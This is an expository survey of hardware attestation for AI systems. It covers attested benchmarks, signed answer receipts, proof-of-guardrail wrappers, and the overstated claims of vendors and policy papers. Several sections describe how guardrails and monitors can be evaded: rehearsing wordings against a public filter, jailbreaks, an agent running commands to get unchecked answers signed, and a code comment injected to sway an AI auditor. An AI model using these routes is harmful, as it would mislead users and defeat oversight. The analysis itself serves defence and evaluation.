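If a model rejects 30% of the loan applications from one group and 20% from the other, *F* is 0.10. The attestation links this number to a model and a test dataset. Somebody still has to decide whether 0.10 is acceptable and whether the applicants in the dataset resemble the bank's real ones.

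Attestations can also form chains. *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, a 2024 conference poster by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues that preceded Laminator, gives the example of a single output that a user can trace to a model, its training dataset and its accuracy on a named test set. Hashes connect the parts, as in the Cambridge protocol.

The Laminator paper also gives an example of what such attestations do not prove. Differential privacy is a training method that adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data. A TEE can attest that the developer used the method, but not that the code implements it correctly.

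Laminator's tests used small classifiers on a CPU, the largest with about 15 million parameters. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models, using a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The system attests training, fine-tuning, compression, benchmark scores and answers.

Language models need far more training data than fits in protected memory. The data stays on a disk that the host can alter, and the training program reads it in random order. Hashing the whole disk beforehand would leave a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and hashing the records as the program reads them would give a different result for each order. The system therefore uses a multiset hash, which multiplies one number per record:

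$$D = h(d_1 \parallel 1) \cdot h(d_2 \parallel 2) \cdots h(d_n \parallel n) \bmod q$$

Here $d_i$ is a record, *i* is its position in the dataset, and *q* is a very large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so *D* is the same however the program shuffles the data. If the host replaces a record or supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 3, *D* changes.

This system also removes much of the overhead seen in the Cambridge prototype. Running MMLU on the full Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes with attestation and 7.73 minutes without. Across three models, attestation added between 0.9% and 2.5% to the running time when the test data was in memory, and between 7.7% and 11.2% when it was on disk. The baseline was the same TDX machine without the extra measurements, so these figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself. The test used the uncompressed model, so auditors don't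 need to substitute a compressed version for a model of this size.

The signed evidence for a benchmark contains hashes of the model, the test data, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the score, which the Cambridge listing left out. But Chantasantitam and colleagues list no sampling settings or system prompt, so here too the measured software would have to fix them.

### Receipts for single answers

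Attesting each answer separately can be slow. In one of the tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues, a short run with Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the machine spent 27 seconds hashing files, including the 15-gigabyte model. With 50 questions in chat sessions, it hashed the model only once, and the total rose from 227 seconds to 256.

The hardware signature also takes time, which matters for very small models. Duddu and colleagues suggest that the TEE generate a signing key at startup, have the hardware attest that key once, and then sign each answer with it. For their smallest model, this reduced the extra time per answer from about 30 milliseconds to 0.9.

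*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for such signed answers. It is an internet draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and which expires after six months. The July 2026 version describes a receipt with 16 required fields, including the time, the TEE's measurements, and hashes of the model, the request and the response.

The draft is unusually careful about what each field proves. The signature shows only that the program inside the TEE stated something, so Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields by how someone could confirm them:

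- Nobody can confirm the model's name or the time from the receipt alone, because the program simply writes them in.
- A user who has the original request and answer can hash them and compare. Someone who has a reference hash for the model can do the same.
- The measurements count as hardware evidence only after a verifier has checked them against the attestation report.

The receipt contains no benchmark score, so a user would have to look up the model's hash in a log of audit results. The Cambridge protocol instead sends the score with the answer.

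| System | Score in the signed evidence | Evidence for single answers | Prototype hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Yes in the text, missing from the listing | Yes, with the score | Amazon Nitro, CPU only |
| Laminator | Yes | Yes | Intel SGX, CPU only |
| PAL\*M | Yes | Yes, also for chat sessions | Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 |
| AIR | No | Yes | Amazon Nitro; Intel TDX with a weaker check |

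Compression is a problem here too. Tsyrulnikov points out that the model hash identifies the stored files, but the software may compress the weights as it loads them. A receipt could contain the hash of the full model even though a compressed version produced the answer. The user needs to check the measured code to find out whether this happens. The receipts also don't cover the GPU, so they can't show that it was in confidential mode.

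The system prompt and settings such as the temperature have no fields of their own. Tsyrulnikov considers adding them in a later version. Users could then reject answers generated at the wrong temperature, but without repeatable software and a copy of the weights, they would have to trust the program to report it correctly.

The request hash may not match the text that the model read, for example if the software cleaned up the request first. Bicakci's grant system therefore records two hashes, one of the file the applicant submitted and one of the cleaned text that went to the model. It also keeps a report of anything suspicious it found, such as instructions hidden in white text.

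Receipts can also reveal private information. If a patient asks a question that the model can answer only with "yes" or "no", anyone who sees the receipt can hash both words and find out which matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but then only people who know that value can check the receipt.

Finally, the draft assumes the program inside the TEE is not malicious. A malicious program could write an answer without running any model and sign a valid receipt for it.

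## Proof-of-Guardrail: proving that a safety filter ran

Many AI services screen a model's outputs with a guardrail, but users can't see whether it is on. Sahara AI's project page *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates this with an invented investment bot. The bot's owner, a company called ALICE, advertises fact-checked answers but has turned off the fact-checker and told the model to promote ALICE stock, exaggerating if necessary.

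*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that gives users signed evidence that a particular public guardrail ran when the bot produced an answer. The developer's prompts stay private.

### A public wrapper around a private agent

The prototype uses OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs tools and talks to people on platforms such as Telegram. It works in five steps:

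1. The developer starts a public program, the wrapper, in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. The wrapper contains the guardrail, and the hardware records the measurement *m* of the whole program.
2. The developer loads the private agent. Nothing measures it.
3. A user sends a question *x*. The wrapper runs the agent, passes its inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail, and produces an answer *r*.
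4. The wrapper computes $d = H(x, r)$, and the hardware signs *m* and *d* together.
5. The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the measurement of the published wrapper, and hashes the question and answer to confirm *d*.

OpenClaw can reach a language model only through a small server inside the wrapper, and that server contains the guardrail. Measured code therefore restricts the agent even though the agent itself is not measured, much as Meta's measured code restricts unmeasured environment variables.

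The Telegram demonstration is weaker than this design because its hash covers only the answer. A developer could save a signed "Yes, that's safe" from a question about tap water and attach it to a question about mixing medicines. The signed document has a timestamp, so a user who checked it could notice that the document was old.

In the paper's example, someone asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The answer in the chat begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", but the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The advice is the same, but the hash of the displayed answer would not match. A careful user has to read the text inside the signed document and disregard the agent's message, which includes the line "tee_verified: true".

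The project page tells users to compare the register PCR2, which covers the application code. The document also contains PCR0, which covers the full enclave image, including the Linux kernel, so comparing both is safer.

### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the answer in another 100. The user's check detected the change every time. Any correct use of hashes and signatures would give this result, so the tests mainly show that the prototype has no obvious bug in its checks. They did not test whether a bad answer could get past an unmodified guardrail.

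The experiment used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, classifies text as safe or unsafe. Loki, an open-source fact-checker, extracts claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence.

| Step | Ordinary server | With proof-of-guardrail | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the answer, chat messages | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
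| Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the answer, factual questions | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Creating the attestation takes another tenth of a second, and checking it takes five milliseconds. The total delay grows by about 41% for chat messages and 28% for factual questions, which fits the 34% average that Jin and colleagues report. These percentages are rough because the times varied a lot between requests. Loki accounts for most of the wait on factual questions, with or without a TEE.

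The machine costs $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. Over 30 days that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The enclave needs the larger machine because it keeps its operating system and all supporting software in memory. A business could easily afford the difference, though it might deter a hobbyist.

### What the filters missed

Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot messages that the Cambridge team also used. It caught 54% of the unsafe items (its recall), and 59% of the items it flagged were really unsafe (its precision). For 1,000 unsafe items, this means

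$$\text{caught} = 0.54 \times 1{,}000 = 540, \qquad \text{missed} = 460$$

$$\text{flagged} = \frac{540}{0.59} \approx 915, \qquad \text{flagged by mistake} \approx 375$$

Each of the 460 missed items can come with a valid proof, because the guardrail ran and the hardware signed its result, even though the verdict was wrong. Not all of these items would lead to a harmful answer, since the agent's model may refuse on its own.

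The number of false alarms depends on how common unsafe items are. The published figures imply that about 23% of the test sample was unsafe, whereas *ToxicChat* (2023) reports a toxicity rate of 7.22% in real conversations. At that rate, there would be about 12,850 safe items for every 1,000 unsafe ones. If Llama Guard 3 still flagged 11% of safe items, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms, and only 28% of the items it flagged would be unsafe. Just under 4% of the items it let through would be unsafe. The filter would therefore roughly halve the share of unsafe items, which is useful but far from what most people would understand by a proof.

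On a test set where roughly half the answers were false, Loki caught 81% of the false answers with a precision of 71%. In a similar set with 1,000 false answers, it would miss 190 and wrongly reject about 330 true ones. Of the answers Loki accepted, 74% were factual, so a user who saw proof that it had run and approved an answer would still have been misled about one time in four.

Better filters exist. *RealGuard* (2026) compares several on five collections of model responses. Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of the harmful responses, almost the same share as in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. Its larger successor, Llama Guard 4, caught 52.5%. Roblox Guard 1.0 caught 86.3%, which would reduce the misses from 460 per 1,000 harmful responses to about 140. A developer could attest any of the three, and the signature would be equally valid.

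Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety. *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective* (Brown, 2026), a response to this and similar work, likewise separates the claim that a guardrail is in place, which is about architecture, from the claim that it works, which is about evidence. Brown's company, BABL AI, sells independent testing of AI systems, so he has an interest in making this argument, but the miss rates support it. He adds that when a language model judges whether an agent behaved well, someone has to test that model too.

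### The models were outside the enclave

The experiment's two main models both ran outside the TEE. GPT-5.1 generated the answers on an outside service, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. The proof covers the code that makes these calls and handles the replies, but not the weights that produced the replies.

A user therefore learns that the wrapper called Llama Guard, but not whether the published version of Llama Guard produced the verdict. If the company hosting the model compressed it heavily, or misconfigured its servers as Anthropic did in August 2025, *m* would stay the same. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can use certificate pinning (accepting only a certificate specified in advance) to show that it reached the genuine service. This identifies the company that answered, but the user still has to decide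 whether to trust that company.

The wrapper also needs a rule for failed calls. A developer who controls the host machine can probably block the enclave's connection to OpenRouter. If the wrapper treated a missing verdict as "safe", every answer would then pass, again with a valid proof. WhatsApp's server had a similar flaw when its main service started despite a failed file check. Because the wrapper's source code is public, users can check how it handles failed calls.

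Loki has a further weakness because its evidence comes from the web. ALICE could publish flattering pages about its own stock, and the fact-checker might find them.

Running Llama Guard inside the enclave would let the attestation cover its weights, but it would probably be slow. The Cambridge prototype ran a model of the same size in a Nitro Enclave and generated less than two tokens per second.

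### Practicing on a public filter

Users can only verify a guardrail whose code is public. A dishonest developer can therefore download the same guardrail and practice on it. Suppose ALICE wants its bot to make a false claim about its profits and tries ten wordings against Loki at home. If Loki missed each one independently with a probability of 19%, the chance that at least one would get through is

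$$1 - 0.81^{10} \approx 88\%$$

In practice, different wordings of one claim tend to pass or fail together, so the true chance may be lower. But the developer can try thousands of wordings and choose them cleverly. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used formal verification on filters built on three kinds of language model and found gaps in all of them that could let harmful content through. Once ALICE has a wording that passes, it can put that wording in the private prompt, and users will get the false claim with a valid proof.

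The wrapper described on the project page also adds a public instruction to the system prompt, telling the bot to be factual and to recommend a licensed adviser. The developer's private prompt is still there and could contain the opposite instruction. Even without a conflict, an instruction may have little effect. *CoSec* (2026) gave two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, the same instruction to protect confidential information in shared online spaces. A proof that the instruction was in the prompt would have been equally valid for both, but the rate of violations fell from 83% to 59% with OpenClaw and stayed at 96% with Hermes.

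Sahara AI's *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe* says the proof leaves "a much narrower problem" and points out that jailbreaking a filter is harder than turning it off. The proof does protect users against developers who forget to switch the filter on. But a developer may not need much skill to jailbreak a filter that misses almost half of the unsafe items even when nobody is trying to fool it.

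Jin and colleagues want the research community to use benchmarks and simulated attacks to decide which open-source guardrails count as best practice. Most users can't judge a filter themselves, so a list of recommended filters would help them avoid weak ones. It would help less against a developer like ALICE, who can practice on a recommended filter too. The community would also have to keep the list current and revoke outdated filters.

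### If the agent can run commands

The other main risk is a flaw in the wrapper. The wrapper includes a small attestation server, which takes a text and has the hardware sign its hash. In the chat demonstration, the agent sends the text to this server. If a private agent managed to run its own command inside the enclave, it could probably send the server an answer that the guardrail had never checked, and the signature and *m* would still be correct.

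In *ClawGuard*, a post about the prototype, Jin therefore claims strong assurance only if the agent can't run arbitrary commands in the enclave. That is a strong assumption for OpenClaw, because running commands is one of its normal functions. OpenClaw also installs plug-ins without enforcing signature checks, according to *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), whose authors maintain a rival version of the program.

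As a remedy, Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code. This would keep out malicious plug-ins, but a prompt could still instruct the agent to use a command tool already in the wrapper. The guardrail would receive the tool call, but Llama Guard screens for harmful content and might not flag a command that contacts a local server. The wrapper would therefore also have to exclude the command tool or run it somewhere that can't reach the attestation server. Developers whose agents depend on their own code would have to publish that code as part of the wrapper or do without the proof.

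### Filters that follow exact rules

For some guardrails, proving that they ran comes close to proving that they worked. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes neural guardrails, in which a model judges the agent's behavior, from symbolic ones, in which ordinary code enforces an exact rule. For example, an airline's agent must not cancel a flight that the customer has already taken, and a few lines of code can compare the dates and block the cancellation. That code would fit easily inside an enclave, and anyone could read it.

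Hong and colleagues found that exact rules could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks for agents with narrow tasks. Simple checks were enough for 95% of these enforceable requirements. When the prompt only stated the enforceable rules, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Symbolic guardrails eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

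The other 26% of the requirements are harder, as is most of what people want from a chatbot. For example, no simple rule can determine whether investment advice is misleading. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on guardrails for agents, qualifies its guarantees. They either hold relative to fixed judgments about what counts as a violation or limit average risk under stated assumptions.

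### Later systems

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, combine both kinds of guardrail in a test environment for regulators. A planning model first turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls, before the agent reads any outside text. A monitor then allows the agent's next call *α* only if

$$H(\alpha) = H(e_j)$$

where $e_j$ is the call the plan expects at that point. In the tests, which used simulated tools, this exact check blocked every attempted deviation. It can't tell whether the plan itself was sensible.

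A separate model judges whether sending personal data to someone would violate European or American privacy rules. It blocked every forbidden disclosure by two of the three agent models tested and 81.8% of those by the third. It allowed 90% to 96% of permitted disclosures. The judge runs inside the TEE on an NVIDIA H100, and the evidence includes a hash of its weights, so a regulator can test the same judge separately. This closes the gap that OpenRouter left in the earlier experiment. But Duddu and colleagues still describe whether the judge is correct as an empirical question, which the attestation does not settle.

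KNOX's attestation does not fully prove even that every filter ran. Besides its monitor, KNOX uses Linux filters to stop a tool from making forbidden requests to the operating system. In a test of 100 such cases, the monitor alone stopped 74, and the two together stopped all 100. The hardware's report does not show that the machine installed the Linux filters. The paper leaves this for future work but later says that regulators can confirm that the kernel enforced the policy, which the design as described doesn't fully support.

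*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system that attests whether the observed actions of an AI agent on a supercomputer stayed within limits derived from its authorized job. This is more direct evidence of behavior than a hash of the agent's code, but its value depends on how good the limits are and what AEGIS can observe.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses a language model to audit private source code and a TEE to attest to the audit program. As in the OpenClaw experiment, the model ran on an outside service. The code's owner could try prompt injection, for example by adding a comment that tells the auditor to answer "True". A person could later find the comment in the signed transcript, but if the injection worked, the hardware would already have signed the wrong verdict.

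## How companies and policy proposals describe attestation, and where they overstate it

Companies that sell attestation have less reason than Jin and colleagues to warn readers that it does not prove safety, and policy proposals often describe it in a sentence or two. Readers can judge these descriptions by asking which of six claims the evidence behind each one can support: that the hardware is genuine, that the machine loaded the listed software, that it loaded the listed weights and settings, that it has not changed since, that a given answer came from it, and that it behaves as stated.

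### Two careful descriptions

Cohere tells customers that they can use attestation to check whether the hardware is genuine, whether its configuration is secure (for example, with debugging turned off), and whether it is running the expected code. It adds that the code "still has to be trustworthy". The measurements cover the firmware, the kernel, the inference workload, the container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver. Together with the encryption key in the attestation report, they support the claims about whether the hardware is genuine, whether it is running the listed software, and where an answer came from. The list does not mention the model weights, so a customer who wants to know which model answered would have to find out whether the workload measurement includes them.

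Prem, which sells access to models that run in TEEs, passes an attestation only if the evidence is authentic, the challenge is fresh, the configuration is acceptable, and the measured values match an approved release. It points out that the manufacturer's signature alone does not establish that match. Under the heading "What attestation does not show", it lists load balancing, scheduling and billing. These limits all concern the service's internal workings, and Prem makes no claim about whether a model might give harmful answers.

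Elsewhere, Prem is less careful and says that customers can verify the hardware in their browser with "no intermediary you need to trust". The browser does run the check, but the customer has to trust everything the check uses: a verification library that Prem publishes, signed reference values from a service called Trustbase and, for GPUs, a result signed by NVIDIA.

### From genuine hardware to a named model

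The security company Fortanix's *AI Attestation* asks whether attestation can prove which model is serving a customer's requests, and answers "Short answer: Yes." It says this is because the workload measurement includes the model's weights and configuration. The measurement includes them only if the developer packages the model that way, as several research prototypes do. The GPU report that Fortanix describes contains the chip's identity, firmware version, driver state and memory protection settings, none of which would change if someone loaded a different model.

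The claim "serving my requests" also requires a key that ties the customer's connection, or the response the customer receives, to the attested machine. Fortanix doesn't mention such a key in its answer.

Fortanix also considers forging a report unrealistic because the signing key "never leaves the hardware". According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, the TEE.Fail attack of October 2025 extracted such keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines with a device that cost about $1,000. The device sits between the processor and its memory, so the attacker needs physical access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* therefore treats custody of the machine separately from isolation and attestation. Without evidence of custody, a customer may be unable to tell whether a genuine chip is in a guarded data center or an attacker's workshop.

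### From one component to the whole service

Venice, an AI service with an encrypted mode, passes each prompt through several machines. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) describes how the developer of a proxy program for the service checked this route. The user's computer encrypts the prompt to a gateway, which runs in a TEE operated by the company Phala. The gateway decrypts the prompt and sends it to an attested router, which forwards it to a GPU machine.

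The user checks only the gateway, whose code is supposed to check the next machine. If that code refuses to send anything to a machine that fails, evidence about the gateway is also indirect evidence about the router. On Venice's route, however, the gateway recorded the result of the check without enforcing it. Bednar found other gaps:

- The gateway built its code at startup, partly from stored files, so no measurement identified the exact program that ran.
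- Someone might have added an SSH key, which gives administrator access from a distance, and the attestation would not have shown it.
- The measured settings allowed public logs and detailed error logs, which could expose pieces of failed requests.
- The measurements did not cover the software that ran the model, or the weights.

A pass can mislead, as with the logging settings. The hash matches because the machine has the approved settings, and those settings permit the logs.

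Delegating a check is not a flaw in itself. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design in which the inference service checks the GPU for users and starts the model only if the check succeeds. Users can then rely on the GPU check as far as they trust the measured program that performs it.

Even a complete chain between the user and the GPU covers only part of what a company does with a model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* analyzes only how to keep the model confidential while it computes answers. It does not cover insecure backups of the weights, for instance.

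### From a past check to the present

Fortanix writes that passing attestation proves that "the intended code is actually running unmodified". It also says, more accurately, that attestation concerns a specific point in time, though a launch measurement may have been taken weeks before the check. Bicakci writes that the system "was launched with the approved software state", which is better because it describes the launch rather than what is running now.

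Prem also reuses a successful check result for 30 seconds. This seems reasonable, but it means Prem cannot claim to run a new check for every request.

A pass can also become outdated as people learn more about the hardware. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022, researchers found vulnerable Intel SGX platforms that still counted as trusted months after the flaws became public. Fortanix claims that a pass proves that "no known vulnerabilities have been introduced", but this is true only if someone has updated the policy since the vulnerabilities became known.

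### From unmodified to safe

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that standardized the TPM, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that customers expect continuous proof that machines are "genuine and behaving correctly". The group explains in the next sentence that this means hardware that meets a security policy. A reader who sees only the short phrase in an article about AI could easily think it refers to a model's answers. The group states the limit well elsewhere in the article, saying that a software hash means something only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit.

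Unmodified software can still leak private data. Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from encrypted Intel TDX machines. The attackers watched how the tokenizer used the processor's cache, without breaking any encryption or changing the software's measurements.

FutureAGI's *What Is Attestation?* defines attestation more broadly, as a verifiable claim about an AI system, including "what guardrails fired". It accepts tamper-evident logs as well as cryptographic evidence. FutureAGI supplies logs and test scores that customers sign themselves, and acknowledges that it "does not produce cryptographic attestations directly".

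In one example, a regulator asks a healthcare company whether its guardrail fired on every request that contained personal data between January and March. The company replies with a signed excerpt from its log. The signature shows that the company vouches for these entries, but not that the log is complete. Even a complete log might not answer the question. Suppose 1,000 requests contained personal data and the guardrail recognized 900 of them. The log would show 900 detections and no failures, because the guardrail classified the other 100 as harmless. To find those 100, someone would have to examine requests that the guardrail let through.

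FutureAGI also recommends running fixed tests for toxicity, bias and accuracy every quarter, so that an auditor can repeat them. These tests provide evidence about behavior, whether or not the package should be called an attestation.

| Company or group | Broad wording | What the evidence can support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | "running the exact code you expect" | Genuine hardware, listed software, origin of the answer | Weights, unless the workload measurement includes them; behavior |
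| Prem | "no intermediary you need to trust" | Genuine hardware and listed software | Independence from the makers of the chips and the verifier; behavior |
| Fortanix | "Short answer: Yes" | Genuine hardware and listed software; listed weights if the developer measures them | Origin of the answer, later changes, behavior |
| Trusted Computing Group | "genuine and behaving correctly" | Genuine hardware and listed software | The model's behavior |
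| FutureAGI | "what guardrails fired" | What the customer recorded and signed; scores on fixed tests | Hardware evidence, completeness of the log, the guardrail's misses |

### From checkable to checked

Chutes' *Private inference* marks models in its catalog as confidential but tells customers not to claim cryptographic attestation "unless DCAP validation actually ran". DCAP is Intel's system for verifying attestation reports. Prem similarly distinguishes fetching the evidence from passing the check. Both are right that a service can offer an attestation report that nobody verifies.

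Software settings determine whether a failed check has consequences. Prem blocks the request by default, but a developer can turn the check off with one setting. AntSeed, a network on which sellers offer AI models, records the result by default and blocks unverified sellers only if the user adds a flag. The Trusted Computing Group warns that attestation has no effect on security if a verifier merely writes results to a log that nobody reads.

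It also matters who wrote the checking program. Cohere says checks are "enforced independently of Cohere", but on AMD hardware Cohere's own proxy checks the processor's evidence. Customers can inspect or replace the proxy, but those who do neither still depend on Cohere. On Intel hardware, Intel offers evidence that the checking service ran unmodified code, but that evidence comes from Intel's own SGX enclaves. It may help against a rogue administrator, but it doesn't help a customer who distrusts Intel.

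*RA-WEBs* (2024) noted that browsers had no built-in attestation check and proposed a protocol that would not require users to install extra software. Bednar mentions a health website, getbased.health, that runs the check in JavaScript as the page loads. But a website's operator supplies the script and could replace it with one that always reports success.

It is unclear how many users check attestations at all. The companies quoted here give no figures, and published studies are hard to find. An IDC survey of more than 600 IT leaders, announced by the Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), found that "validation challenges" persist. Unmitigated Risk reports that 84% named attestation validation as their top challenge. These answers suggest that checking is difficult, but they do not show how often people do it.

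The public registry *Is private inference real yet?* re-verifies evidence from providers every day on behalf of others, covering roughly twenty providers according to Bednar. The registry lists governance, backdoors and the transparency of upgrades as things its software cannot check automatically. Its results also apply to the evidence it received, so visitors still have to verify their own connections.

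### What a regulator could require

Many rules for advanced AI depend on how much computing power went into training. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 10 September 2026) points out that such thresholds do not cover inference, the stage at which a model answers requests. The paper rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference, using documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

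For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. Ansari thinks a national regulator could directly require seven: usage records for each request, customer identification, access licenses, output filters, regional limits, rate limits and a way to shut a deployment down. The readiness rating refers to the technology, not to how well it would resist evasion.

Attested inference is rated "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration. Google and Amazon offer TEEs to their cloud customers, and NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode. But as of May 2026, none of the four companies documented attestation in the interface customers use to send requests to a model. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. Cohere and Prem already offer attested inference, which supports this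 view.

The paper defines attested inference broadly, as letting a third party confirm that a specific model in a specific TEE produced a given output. But Ansari lists certificates that link an output to its input and weights as a separate mechanism that would need roughly five to ten years of research. A law that only required companies to expose existing TEE reports might therefore give a regulator evidence about hardware and software but not about which model produced an answer. The law would also have to require a link between the answer, its input and the model's weights.

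Ansari's argument that attestation can detect a model retrained to evade safeguards also depends on the measurement covering the weights. On Venice's route, the measurement did not cover them.

The usefulness of attestation also depends on who can act as verifier. Ansari considers it a supporting tool in national law but a central one in a treaty, because several countries could set up a shared authority to check the reports. Ansari rates attestation as blocked when companies regulate themselves, since the companies being checked would also set the standards. That rating depends partly on how the paper defines self-regulation, and Ansari acknowledges that an industry group with independent auditors or accredited laboratories might do better.

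A treaty that limits what AI models can do would also need trustworthy test results. None of the companies whose evaluation tools Ansari examined signs its results cryptographically. Prototypes such as Attestable Audits show how a TEE could sign results, but somebody would still have to choose good tests.

Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs AI models on its own servers. Attested inference is rated "partial" because such a state might compromise the chip vendor's keys. Attestation is also rated adequate against an operator with medium resources but not against one with few, which is puzzling because the weaker operator should be easier to stop. Ansari assigned these ratings alone, and a second rater checked only some of the readiness ratings.

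*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, argues that TEEs could help monitor AI systems without exposing private data. It argues that this has become practical because confidential virtual machines can run general software. Mathematical proofs could provide stronger guarantees, but they slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. A government could use a TEE to confirm that an agreed monitoring program ran, but it would have to test separately how much misuse the program catches.

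### What existing rules and audits accept

FutureAGI calls attestation "a procurement requirement" in 2026 but doesn't name a law or standard that requires it.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to the financial sector. According to IT Brief New Zealand, IDC found that 77% of organizations are more likely to consider confidential computing because DORA explicitly requires protection for data in use. Attestation may help a bank show that it protects such data, but a passed report may not be sufficient proof under the law.

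The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, gives guidelines to cloud providers and explains which risks remain for users even if providers follow them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, presents attested TEEs as a way to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data and the integrity of code.

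EY's audit of Apple's Private Cloud Compute comes closest to accepting attestation as evidence, because the controls it covered include comparing new servers' measurements with Apple's log. In these examples, attestation supports claims about data protection or the machine, but in none of them does it support a claim that a model's answers are acceptable.

### A narrow proof and an unsupported promise

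Defenders of attestation can reply that the alternative is usually worse. Bednar concludes that, despite the gaps in Venice's service, its attestation provides "substantially more evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to log". Unmitigated Risk is very critical of the hardware's security record but also defends the technology. Its main example is the messaging app Signal, which uses TEEs so that even its own servers cannot see who is contacting whom.

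This reply is convincing as a comparison, because the attestation gave Bednar specific settings to examine and criticize, and a customer can't do much with a bare promise. Bednar also argues that Intel is unlikely to help a small AI company forge reports, because getting caught would ruin its reputation. This argument is weaker if a government is applying pressure. The Trusted Computing Group notes that an unexplained hash offers no protection if a state forces a cloud provider to install compromised software.

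None of this requires broad wording. Fortanix could keep its "yes" on which model serves a request and add the conditions. For a hospital that uses an attested AI service, a more exact version might read as follows, with invented details:

> At 14:05 on 7 October 2026, the hospital's own proxy checked a report, signed by an Intel processor, showing that the machine had loaded version 3.2 of the server program. An outside reviewer has read the source code and rebuilt the program. When the program started on 1 October, it hashed the model's weights and got 7c1e. There is no evidence on whether the weights in memory have changed since then. The program accepts only one system prompt and temperature setting. The proxy encrypted the hospital's requests to the key in the report. NVIDIA's service checked the GPU's firmware and driver. In September, an independent auditor asked the same model 500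 medical questions, using the same prompt and settings, and doctors judged 12 of the answers dangerous.
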